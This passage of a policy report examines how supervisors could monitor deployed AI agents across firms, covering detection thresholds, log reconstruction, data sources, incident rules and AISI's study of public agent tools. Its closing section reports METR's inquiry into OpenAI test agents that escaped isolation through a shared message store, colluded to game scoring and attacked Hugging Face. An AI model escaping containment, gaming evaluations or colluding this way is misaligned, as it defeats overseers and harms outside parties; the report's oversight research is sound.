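The threshold creates a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms, which is severe when real problems are rare. Suppose the 1,000 agents in the invented ecosystem make 200,000 payments a day, of which 20 are abnormal. A detector that catches 90 per cent of abnormal payments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones would raise 18 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Checking every alarm for ten minutes would take 42 analysts working eight-hour days.

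Raising the threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent. Each day the detector would then raise 12 correct alarms and 200 false ones, which five analysts could check, but it would miss eight abnormal payments instead of two. The supervisor would have to decide how many missed cases to accept in exchange for a smaller staff.

Watching several firms together can reduce false alarms. Suppose each of Penny's four deployers has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any hour. Together they would raise about one a day. If the alarms are independent, at least three of the four would raise a false alarm in the same hour only about once in 29 years, so a triple alarm would be strong evidence of a common cause, perhaps at Penny. A supervisor would still have to rule out innocent common causes, such as a big sale day, when all four firms would look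 abnormal at once.

Choosing the baseline is hard when firms share suppliers. Suppose 45 agents fail in one day, against an average of 10. If the analyst assumes that failures are independent, 45 is 11 standard deviations above average. If the analyst uses the ecosystem's history, which has a standard deviation of 24, it is only 1.5 standard deviations above and would probably raise no alarm. That history includes days on which a shared model failed, so shared failures look ordinary against it. The analyst can avoid this by sorting the failures by model, which requires the map of who uses which model. Alder's agents would account for about seven failures on an average day, so if they account for 41 of the 45, Alder is the likely source.

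*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report, found that practitioners have trouble with baselines even for a single system. Participants in its workshops asked how to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger action. They also lacked reliable sets of correctly labelled cases, without which nobody can measure a detector's catch rate or false-alarm rate, so the 90 and 1 per cent in the example would be guesses. A developer can also change a system's normal behaviour overnight by updating its model.

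Because of these problems, a supervisor would need frequent data. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments and technical documents through periodic reports, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such reports may not let regulators monitor agents effectively. A quarterly report could state the average number of failures correctly and still omit the day with 45 failures.

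### Reconstructing an event across several firms

When something goes wrong between firms, each firm's log may look correct on its own. Forensic investigators, such as those who trace computer break-ins, combine the logs to establish what happened, in what order and why.

Suppose the shopping app's customers complain that they paid twice. The investigators would ask the app and Penny to suspend routine deletion of their logs, and would then match each order in one log with a payment in the other. This is easy if both firms recorded the same transaction number. If not, the investigators would have to match by time and amount, which is harder because at 200,000 payments a day, about 12 fall in a five-second window on average.

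The firms' clocks may also disagree. Suppose the app's log shows a payment request going out at 10:02:07, but Penny's log shows it arriving at 10:02:04, 3 seconds before it was sent. Penny's log shows the confirmation going out at 10:02:05, and the app's log shows it arriving at 10:02:10, 5 seconds later. If both messages took the same time, Penny's clock is 4 seconds slow (half the difference between −3 and 5) and each message took 1 second.

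With the clocks aligned, the investigators can put the events in order. The app's agent waited two seconds for a confirmation, then repeated its request at 10:02:09, one second before the confirmation arrived. Penny treated the repeat as a new order. The double charge would not have happened if the agent had waited longer or the payment service had recognised the duplicate.

The investigators would then test the explanation by recreating the conditions and running the agent again. An AI agent may behave differently each time it gets the same task, so they would need many runs. If the agent repeated its request in 30 of 100 runs, that would show the explanation is possible, but only the original logs could show that this was what happened that morning.

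Rao and colleagues report that practitioners already struggle to log activity across infrastructure spread over many machines, and that identifiers for agents are neither standard nor mature. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, calls for each agent to have a unique, stable identity and a record linking it to the person or firm it acts for. These records could expose customers, since the times and details of an agent's activity may identify its user even without a name. Investigators would also need firms to hand over their logs.

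### Estimating effects without an experiment

Even with a complete record of every purchase, a supervisor would not know what customers would have paid without agents. Applied economists estimate such effects by finding a comparison group, often using a method called difference-in-differences, which resembles the comparison in the German petrol-station study.

Suppose grocers in some towns start to use pricing agents. Over the next year, the price of a standard basket of shopping rises from £100 to £106 in those towns, and from £100 to £102.50 in towns without agents. The rise in towns without agents measures ordinary inflation, so the estimated effect of the agents is £6 − £2.50 = £3.50 per basket. Over a million baskets that is £3.5 million, although few individual shoppers would notice the difference.

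The estimate assumes that prices in both groups of towns would have risen equally without the agents. Economists check whether prices moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't prove they would have kept doing so. Grocers may have bought pricing agents because they expected a new housing estate to bring in customers, and prices might have risen anyway. The agents may also affect prices in the comparison towns. If a national chain responded to the agents by raising its prices by £1 everywhere, the true effect would be £4.50.

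To rule out the first problem, economists look for a natural experiment, an event that changes the use of agents for reasons unrelated to prices. An outage at a model developer or a new law in one region might be one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* ends with a call for natural-experiment studies of shifts toward or away from a shared algorithm.

An economist who studies only the first week after a launch could also overstate its lasting effect. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model agents acted as shippers in an experimental freight market where prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. The agents agreed with one another to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

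Prices are only one outcome to measure. If three shops each refuse 5 per cent of customers independently, one customer in 8,000 is refused by all three. If the shops use the same model and it rejects the same people each time, one in 20 is refused by all three. Each shop's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so an economist would have to link the shops' decisions about the same customers to see the difference.

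### What CAISI and the Singapore meeting covered

In March 2026, CAISI published a report by Rao and colleagues on monitoring deployed AI (NIST AI 800-4). The report covers monitoring of an AI system and what directly interacts with it, but explicitly excludes monitoring of the wider ecosystem, such as how many firms adopt AI.

The researchers began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, using three language models to suggest alternatives. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of a consortium that NIST runs. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme and revised the categories, while the literature review grew to 87 papers. The six resulting categories of monitoring overlap only partly with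 a supervisor's tasks.

| CAISI's category | Question it answers | Nearest supervisory task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Spotting abnormal activity |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure give consistent service? | Spotting abnormal activity; reconstructing events |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with good outputs? | None |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Spotting abnormal activity |
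| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | None |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Estimating effects |

The table has no entries for counting deployers or measuring concentration, because CAISI excluded both from the start. The remarks record what participants chose to raise, so they do not show how common a problem is. The researchers also stopped collecting papers in June 2025, before many of the agents now in use existed.

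Several of the problems the participants and papers raised nevertheless concern many systems at once:

- Firms have no central body to which they report AI incidents, the existing databases use different criteria, and much of what those databases contain comes from the news.
- Developers often do not know how their models are used unless deployers tell them.
- Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and its users may have no central provider that could monitor them.
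- A harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one case, so a system that collects individual incidents will miss it.

Participants also asked who should monitor, and who could act on what they found. They left both questions open.

Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety research in May 2026, after which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including developers, government institutes and academics, published shared research priorities. These include methods to trace how models spread and how people use them, identify the source of AI-generated material, and monitor who uses large amounts of computing power. For agents, the contributors asked for identifiers and reputation systems, ways to monitor the people who provide agents with computing power, field observation of agents in real use, and research into where intervention would work best. They also wanted researchers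 to monitor groups of agents so that someone could detect and stop a coordinated attack.

These proposals would help a supervisor count agents and reconstruct events, but they would help less with measuring dependence, because the listed monitoring methods do not include finding out how many deployers share a supplier. The contributors also wrote that hostile users can get around most of these methods, and that even good methods often go unused. The evidence on identification supports their caution. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, agents that browse the web often ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do, and some seem designed to get past systems that block bots. A supervisor who counted only the agents that identify themselves would miss many of these.

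## Where would the data on deployed agents come from?

Most of the data would have to come from private companies, because they run the agents and keep the logs. Each company records only its own part of a transaction, and few have any duty to share their records. Outsiders can gather some evidence from public sources, but it seldom covers what an agent did.

### Who holds the records of one purchase

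The washing machine sale involves more companies than the three that run agents. Suppose the shopping app rents its model from a cloud company, the model host, which runs the model on its servers and answers the app's requests. The developer only trained the model. Suppose too that the agent finds products through a search service, its tool provider.

When the customer asks for a machine under £400, the app sends the host a request containing her message, the agent's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool (here, product search) and its inputs. Because the model can't run the search itself, the app's software reads the tool call, queries the search service, and sends the results to the host in a new request so that the model can choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent has found the £380 machine,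 received its new price of £395 and ordered payment.

| Party | What its records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her request and the £395 charge | The earlier price and the rejected machines |
| Deployer (the app maker) | Each step its own agent took | Why the price rose, and how the fraud check worked |
| Model host | Requests and the model's replies | Whether the app carried out the tool calls |
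| Developer | At most, usage totals from the host | What anyone used the model for |
| Tool provider (the search service) | The query and the results | Whether the customer bought anything |
| Retailer | Visits, price changes and the order | Whether the visitor was an agent, unless it identified itself |
| Payment service | The amount, both parties and the fraud check | The search and the earlier price |

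If the customer asks why she paid £15 more than the first price, no single party can tell her. The app's log shows that the price changed before the purchase. The retailer's log shows that its pricing agent reacted to extra visits, but not whose visits they were. Someone would have to combine the two logs to learn that her own agent may have pushed up the price.

A developer that hosts its own models holds more of this record but still has trouble following an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company cannot reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same piece of work. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade ordered by its model takes place, because the customer's software decides what to do with the order.

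The deployer's log is usually the agent's own record of its reasoning, its actions and what its tools returned. If the agent runs a program, the log shows the command and the output, but not what the program did in between, such as reading a private key. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that records the network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system) of every program an agent starts. These records don't depend on what the agent reports, but only someone with access to the machine can collect them.

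If the app maker instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would see nothing after the download, and no cloud company would receive the requests. Each such deployer would be a separate host, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that data would be difficult to collect at scale from hosts so small and scattered. The retailer and the payment service would still have a record of the sale, but the record would not identify the model that made the purchase.

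### What developers publish about use

Developers have begun to publish studies of how people use their agents. To protect privacy, software classifies the conversations and the researchers see only aggregated results. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Its model, Claude, rated each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. About 80 per cent of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

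These figures rest on Claude's reading of each call, which Anthropic's staff checked against internal data where they could. To keep individual customers from being identified, the system also leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform. A dangerous new use would probably start with a few customers, so it would be missing from the results.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If ten coding agents make 100 calls each and 100 shopping agents make ten each, coding accounts for half of the calls but only 9 per cent of the agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so its share of agents was probably smaller.

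Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its coding product, Claude Code. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only sessions in which a person was giving instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial share of activity happens without a person present, and supervisors would most want to know about those agents. The company also cannot see what happens after a session, such as whether anyone used the code.

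*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and other office work. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In a 28-day period, 17.3 per cent of active users with business accounts used Codex, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those with personal accounts. The researchers, all OpenAI employees or contractors, treated Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot. But 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT exchanges used a tool and almost 40 per cent of Codex exchanges did not, so a different definition would give a different count of agents.

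Both companies' studies are good evidence of what people delegate to a particular product. But each covers one developer's models and combines its customers' data, so it cannot show which firms share a supplier or whether two firms' agents interacted.

### What outsiders can measure

Deployers can measure their own use precisely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on Microsoft's records of how individual engineers used coding agents over time, which the researchers could match to staff records. Researchers without such access look for traces on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, such as the line Claude Code adds by default to credit itself as co-author. These traces reveal some users, but not how many people could have used the agent and chose not to. If 50 engineers leave traces, the adoption rate is 50 per cent in a group of 100 and 5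 per cent in a group of 1,000. AISI's monitor of agent tools, which relies on public downloads, has a similar problem.

Outsiders can also look for signs of AI writing in public documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a detector of AI-written text on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. It flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. Anyone can repeat this without a government's permission. However, such detectors make mistakes, and they would miss an agent that sets prices or makes payments, because it publishes no text.

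Unlike developers' data, business surveys can cover firms that run models on their own machines. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A bank running one trial and a bank running thousands of agents could both give that answer. The index also cautions that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

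For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, researchers from several universities chose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates. They looked for 45 items of information about each, including its developer, tools, safeguards and evaluations, and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 had no public information. The researchers did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

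The index is useful for comparing what developers disclose about well-known products, but it was not meant to cover every deployed agent. Its criteria exclude agents that a company uses only internally and agents built for one narrow field, so the shopping, pricing and fraud-checking agents in the washing machine sale would probably all be missing.

### Incident databases and legal reports

Incident databases record failures instead of use, and their definitions of an incident differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires harm to have occurred. If a bank clerk stopped an agent from sending £1 million to the wrong account, only the AI Incident Database's definition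 would cover it. The researchers found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

The databases also have no agreed way to count a fault that affects many deployers. If an update to one model made agents at 300 shops charge customers twice, editors could record one incident or 300. A supervisor would need both numbers, as with counts of agents.

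Some reports will be compulsory in the European Union. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that puts it on the market, to monitor its performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident.

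Both articles depend on which systems count as high-risk, and the EU has postponed those rules from 2 August 2026. Under an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are therefore unlikely to produce much data before December 2027. National authorities may not be ready to use that data when it arrives. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* attributes part of the delay to member states' difficulty in appointing enforcers.

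Even after those dates, most of the agents discussed here would be outside the rules. Shopping is not a listed use, and a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Overpaying for a washing machine by £15 would not qualify. The rules may work better for groups of agents in sensitive fields. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes draft guidelines under which agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose count as a single system. If one agent reads job applications, another scores them and a third ranks the candidates, their provider could not avoid the rules by presenting them as three harmless tools.

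In the United States, California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of these incidents includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer without injuring anyone, so the state may learn of certain dangers before they cause harm. New York has adopted the same definition. These rules apply to developers, so neither state would receive a report from a shop whose agent overcharged its customers.

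### What governments could ask for

Stein and colleagues listed data that governments could request from companies, based on information that had proved useful in other regulated industries. They also gave the drawbacks of each item.

| Data | What a government could do with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | Follow the growth of AI applications | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
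| Use by sector | Find over-reliance and concentration in critical sectors | May show competitors where the market has gaps |
| Use by region | Compare AI use with economic outcomes | May show competitors where the market has gaps |
| Model host's downtime | Reduce the harm from outages | Competition already encourages hosts to avoid outages |
| Intended use of requests, such as screening CVs | Decide which uses need attention first | May show competitors where the market has gaps |
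| Extent of tool use | Assess how independently systems could act | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and consenting users may be unrepresentative |
| Misuse, such as refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and test safeguards | Firms may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the data |
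| Incident reports | Prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Cost to firms, and difficulty in defining an incident |

Model hosts usually hold the first four items, and the companies that build applications usually hold the next three. Data on use by sector would help most in measuring shared dependence. To calculate a concentration index for the hosts that hospitals use, a government would need figures from every large host, and it would still not know which hospitals could switch to another supplier.

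The list would be less useful for studying agents that deal with one another. None of the nine items covers prices, payments or messages between firms' agents, because the paper is mainly about language models and their applications. It argues by analogy, for example with the payment data that Britain's Office for National Statistics receives, and does not test the list on AI companies. It recommends that governments start with a few requests, check whether the answers are useful and then revise the questions.

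### Making the records fit together

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, published in July 2026, Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale did not yet exist. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Keeping every model request, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive for the bank, and other companies hold some of the data and do not share it. Automated checks use computing power, and people who know banking must review what the checks flag.

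The article supports its argument with examples, not a survey of firms' systems, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. Some of the costs may fall quickly. Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one set of safety checks from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a check that needs little computing on all traffic and a more demanding one only on suspicious cases. Lower costs would not help with data held by other companies, so the sharing problem looks harder to solve than the cost.

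Srikumar and Nguyen advise firms to monitor risky agents more closely than harmless ones. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three criteria: how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do. This approach is sensible for a single firm, but it could hide failures across a market. A price change is minor and easy to reverse, so a retailer following this advice would keep few records of its pricing agent. If four retailers' agents were holding prices up, the evidence would be spread across thousands of such changes.

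Firms that save only a sample of their records would need a common rule for choosing them, as well as a common format. Suppose a shopping app and a payment company handle the same 200,000 payments a day, and each saves a random one in 1,000 to reduce costs. Each would save about 200 a day, but any given payment has only a one in a million chance of being in both samples, so on average the firms would save the same payment once every five days. If they instead agreed to save every payment whose shared number ended in 000, they would both save the same 200 or so.

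Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Supervisors would also need the format to include a transaction number that passes from firm to firm, and an identifier for each agent. Stein and colleagues recommended in 2024 that agents carry identifiers showing people that they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable. By the end of 2025, most agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* still did not disclose by default that they were AI. Deployers may have reasons for this. For example, a retailer that knew an agent had a £400 limit might raise the price to £399.

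The records reveal more about customers when they are easier to link. A search for a pushchair reveals little on its own, but combined with a clinic booking and a search for a larger flat, it could reveal a pregnancy. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tests, with invented users, how much of a user's personal profile someone could infer from the record of an agent's tool calls. It recommends that firms record less detail in the calls and results, delete records sooner and restrict the linking of records across services. A supervisor investigating an event across several firms would want more detailed records that are kept longer and are easier to link.

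As a compromise, firms could keep their own logs for a limited time and link them only when a supervisor names a specific event. This would help explain a double charge that customers had complained about, but to find a price rise that nobody had noticed, the supervisor would need regular data on many ordinary sales. Daily totals for each product might be enough for this, and they would expose customers much less than individual records.

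Governments can obtain data by agreement or by law. Stein and colleagues consider agreements lighter and more flexible, but the firms with the best government relations may supply the most information, which would bias the results. They suggest extending the voluntary testing agreements that AISI and CAISI have with developers to cover data on use. This would still leave out the retailer, the payment service and most deployers, which have no such agreements. For compulsory requests, they point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which allows the Office for National Statistics to require businesses to answer its surveys. Regulators could go further and require continuous reporting, as American securities regulators did with their audit trail of share orders.

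Firms would be more willing to report faults if the data were confidential, and confidentiality would keep their sales figures from rivals. However, Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. For example, if a supervisor could not publicly name a payment service that kept double-charging people, customers would go on using it.

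### Which gaps more analysts could fill

With more analysts, a public body could make better use of data that is already public. It could combine incident databases and remove duplicates, update the agent index more often, track traces of agents on GitHub and run larger surveys. None of this would require new legal powers, although firms might answer a compulsory survey more reliably. The body would learn more about well-known products and broad trends than about individual transactions.

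Analysts would need the firms' consent, or a legal power to demand access, to see developers' usage data, deployers' logs or payment records. Developers could let outside researchers use the developers' privacy-preserving software to investigate their own questions, without releasing any conversations. If a deployer runs its own model, the data would have to come from the deployer. Payment services may be the best place to start, because they record a sale whichever model the agent uses and wherever it runs.

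Some data would be unavailable even with legal power to demand it, because nobody records it. Anthropic, for example, cannot hand over complete sessions of its API customers' agents if it cannot link the requests that make up each session. A retailer cannot report how many of its visitors are agents if the agents don't identify themselves. Firms would first have to change their software, and someone with engineering skills would have to specify what it should record.

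Legal power also works only if the supervisor knows what to ask for. If a law required deployers only to name the models they rent, the supervisor would still miss any model they depend on indirectly, such as one used in a payment service's fraud check.

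## What have evaluation institutes managed when they looked beyond single models?

Evaluators have looked beyond single models in two kinds of work. AISI surveyed the tools that programmers publish for agents to find out what people use agents for. In the summer of 2026, evaluators also investigated groups of agents that had acted outside their instructions, once at OpenAI and once inside AISI. The survey is a step toward counting agents, and the investigations come close to what a supervisor would do to reconstruct an event. None of this work measured how much deployers depend on the same suppliers or how agents affect prices.

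### AISI's Societal Resilience programme

AISI's Societal Resilience programme studies the risks of widespread AI use, including market instability from interacting agents, which AISI planned to model. The programme dates from 2025, but AISI had already offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 in October 2024 for work on what it called systemic AI safety. It announced 20 winners the following April. It has since run a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common tasks at work, and in May 2026 it agreed to collaborate with Microsoft on societal resilience research.

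As of 26 October 2026, no post listed on AISI's site announced results on market instability, although AISI keeps some of its research private. Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools is the closest AISI's public work has come to monitoring an ecosystem. The study was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, and one aim was to see whether public information could give financial regulators early warning that agents were starting to move money.

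### How the tool study worked

Agents from different developers can use the same tools because most support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. To offer tools to agents, a programmer writes a small program called an MCP server. A server for email might offer one tool that reads messages and another that sends them. Many programmers publish their servers, so Stein could study them without asking any company for its logs.

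Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned MCP servers and had at least one star, and added the servers listed in Smithery, an online catalogue. This produced 73,338 candidates, including duplicates, documentation and unrelated code. Stein removed the duplicates and the projects without stars, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check that each remaining description belonged to a real server and to list the server's tools. This left 19,388 servers.

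The same model then classified each tool by whether it lets an agent perceive (read or look something up), reason (analyse or plan) or act (change something outside itself). CAISI had published these categories in 2025. The model also classified each server by whether it gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's booking system, or a general one, such as the whole web. It then matched each tool to a type of work in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks.

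O\*NET contains 18,796 tasks, too many to show a model at once, so Stein arranged them in a tree, adapting a method Anthropic had used to classify conversations. The model picked one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 groups within that field, and then one of about 47 tasks within that group. Its choices at the two lower levels were less reliable, and the main results use only the 12 fields.

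To check the model's work, 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers.

| Classification | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to make payments | 83% | 0.42 |
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Field of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Field of work, by tool | 74% | 0.57 |
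| Narrow or general environment | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when labellers agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The correction matters here because 67 per cent of the tools are for software and IT, so two people who assigned fields at random, but in the right proportions, would agree nearly half the time. The labellers were experts in machine learning, not in classifying occupations, and Stein lists checks by O\*NET specialists as future work.

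To cross-check the official categories, Stein used topic modelling. Software turned each server's description into a list of numbers and grouped similar descriptions into clusters. A quarter of the servers fitted no cluster, but the rest formed recognisable groups, such as trading, e-commerce and security.

### What the tool study found

Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose even more, from 21 to 71 per cent. Most of the change came from tools for controlling a computer or a web browser. Monthly downloads of all the servers grew from about 80,000 to 14 million over the year or so to February 2026.

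Mistakes by the classifier are unlikely to have created the trend toward action. If the model mislabelled one tool in five at random, in both directions, the measured share of action tools would be 0.2 + 0.6 × the true share. Measured shares of 27 and 65 per cent would then correspond to true shares of about 12 and 75 per cent. Random errors flatten a trend, so the real rise would have been larger. However, errors average out only when no single tool has much weight in the result. Thirteen servers accounted for 79 per cent of the downloads from NPM, one of the two software libraries that supplied download figures, so a wrong label on one of those could shift the result.

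Stein described the trends by regression, fitting curves that gave more weight to months with more downloads. The curve for action tools has the form

*y*(*t*) = *L* − (*L* − *y*₀)e^(−*kt*)

where *y*₀ is the share at the start, *L* is the ceiling that the share approaches and *k* sets the speed. A curve of this type can describe the past well and still say little about the future. For general-purpose tools, whose share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 per cent, a similar curve levelled off at 55 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ceiling ran from 50 to 100.

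The important result for the Bank of England was the growth in public servers able to make payments, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold in the same period, from about 4,888. Comparing servers with tools is rough, but it suggests that payment tools grew about as fast as the rest. The type of payment may matter more to a regulator. Stein found a trend toward tools that let an agent transfer cryptocurrency directly, where there is less regulatory oversight and often no way to reverse a mistake.

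### What downloads leave out

Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures, and those figures count installations, not use. A firm that installs a server once adds one to the count even if its agent sends 10,000 emails, while a programmer who installs it on a new machine every morning adds one a day. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely and copies that companies keep on their own systems. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

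The method also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools for reading and one for sending, 100 installations count as 900 uses of perception tools and 100 of action tools, even if everyone installed it only to send.

The study covers no private tools, so it probably understates the use of agents where the stakes are highest. Most of the public action tools support occupations rated as medium consequence, such as systems administration, based on a survey in which American workers rated the effects of their own decisions. Finance was the exception, with more tools than expected for such a high-stakes field.

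Downloads will also reveal less about any one industry as people come to favour general-purpose tools. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a web browser can book a train or empty an account, and the download looks the same either way. Agents are also starting to write tools. Among newly published servers, the share with visible signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. If agents come to build each tool when they need it and then discard it, there will be nothing public to count, and Stein accepts that the method will then stop being useful.

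Stein therefore compares the method with three other ways in which a government could learn about agents.

| | Public agent tools | Web scraping (news, job adverts, company sites) | Interviews and surveys of regulated firms | Usage data from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives early warning? | Yes | Yes | No, months or years late | Partly, once use begins |
| Covers many users? | Partly, mostly developers | Partly | Partly, mostly critical firms | Yes, if companies agree |
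| Identifies who the users are? | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses? | Partly, public tools only | Partly, public announcements only | Yes, if answers are compulsory | Partly |
| Cheap to run? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, if access exists |

Based on this comparison, a government should start with public tools or web scraping while it is exploring and has no clear public cases to examine. It should move to surveys, interviews and usage data once it knows what to ask about. In the study with the Bank, officials would learn from a rise in payment tools which firms to interview.

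Stein supports the claim of early warning with examples. In one, a programmer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. But a few successes do not show how many published tools were never followed by a similar feature from an AI company. A supervisor would need that number to judge how often such a warning is false.

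### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR, an independent non-profit that does the same kind of testing as government institutes, carried out evaluators' first large investigation of a group of agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack grew out of a routine test. From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into test software through one particular weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

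Many of these agents had impossible tasks, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way. The agents' written reasoning shows them looking for ways to pass without solving the task. They soon worked out the correct answers, but they expected a checker to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

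The group achieved things that METR thinks its members could not have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed the tendency to cheat but not this division of labour.

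Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They worked with a copy of the message store and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample consists mostly of participants, so it cannot show how common participation was. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message store, whether or not they attacked anyone.

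To check how complete the records were, the team then drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the store, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times for each agent, so the team reconstructed when each action happened and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

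Nobody could have read the material in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. So the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. That amount equals 4 per cent of CAISI's annual budget.

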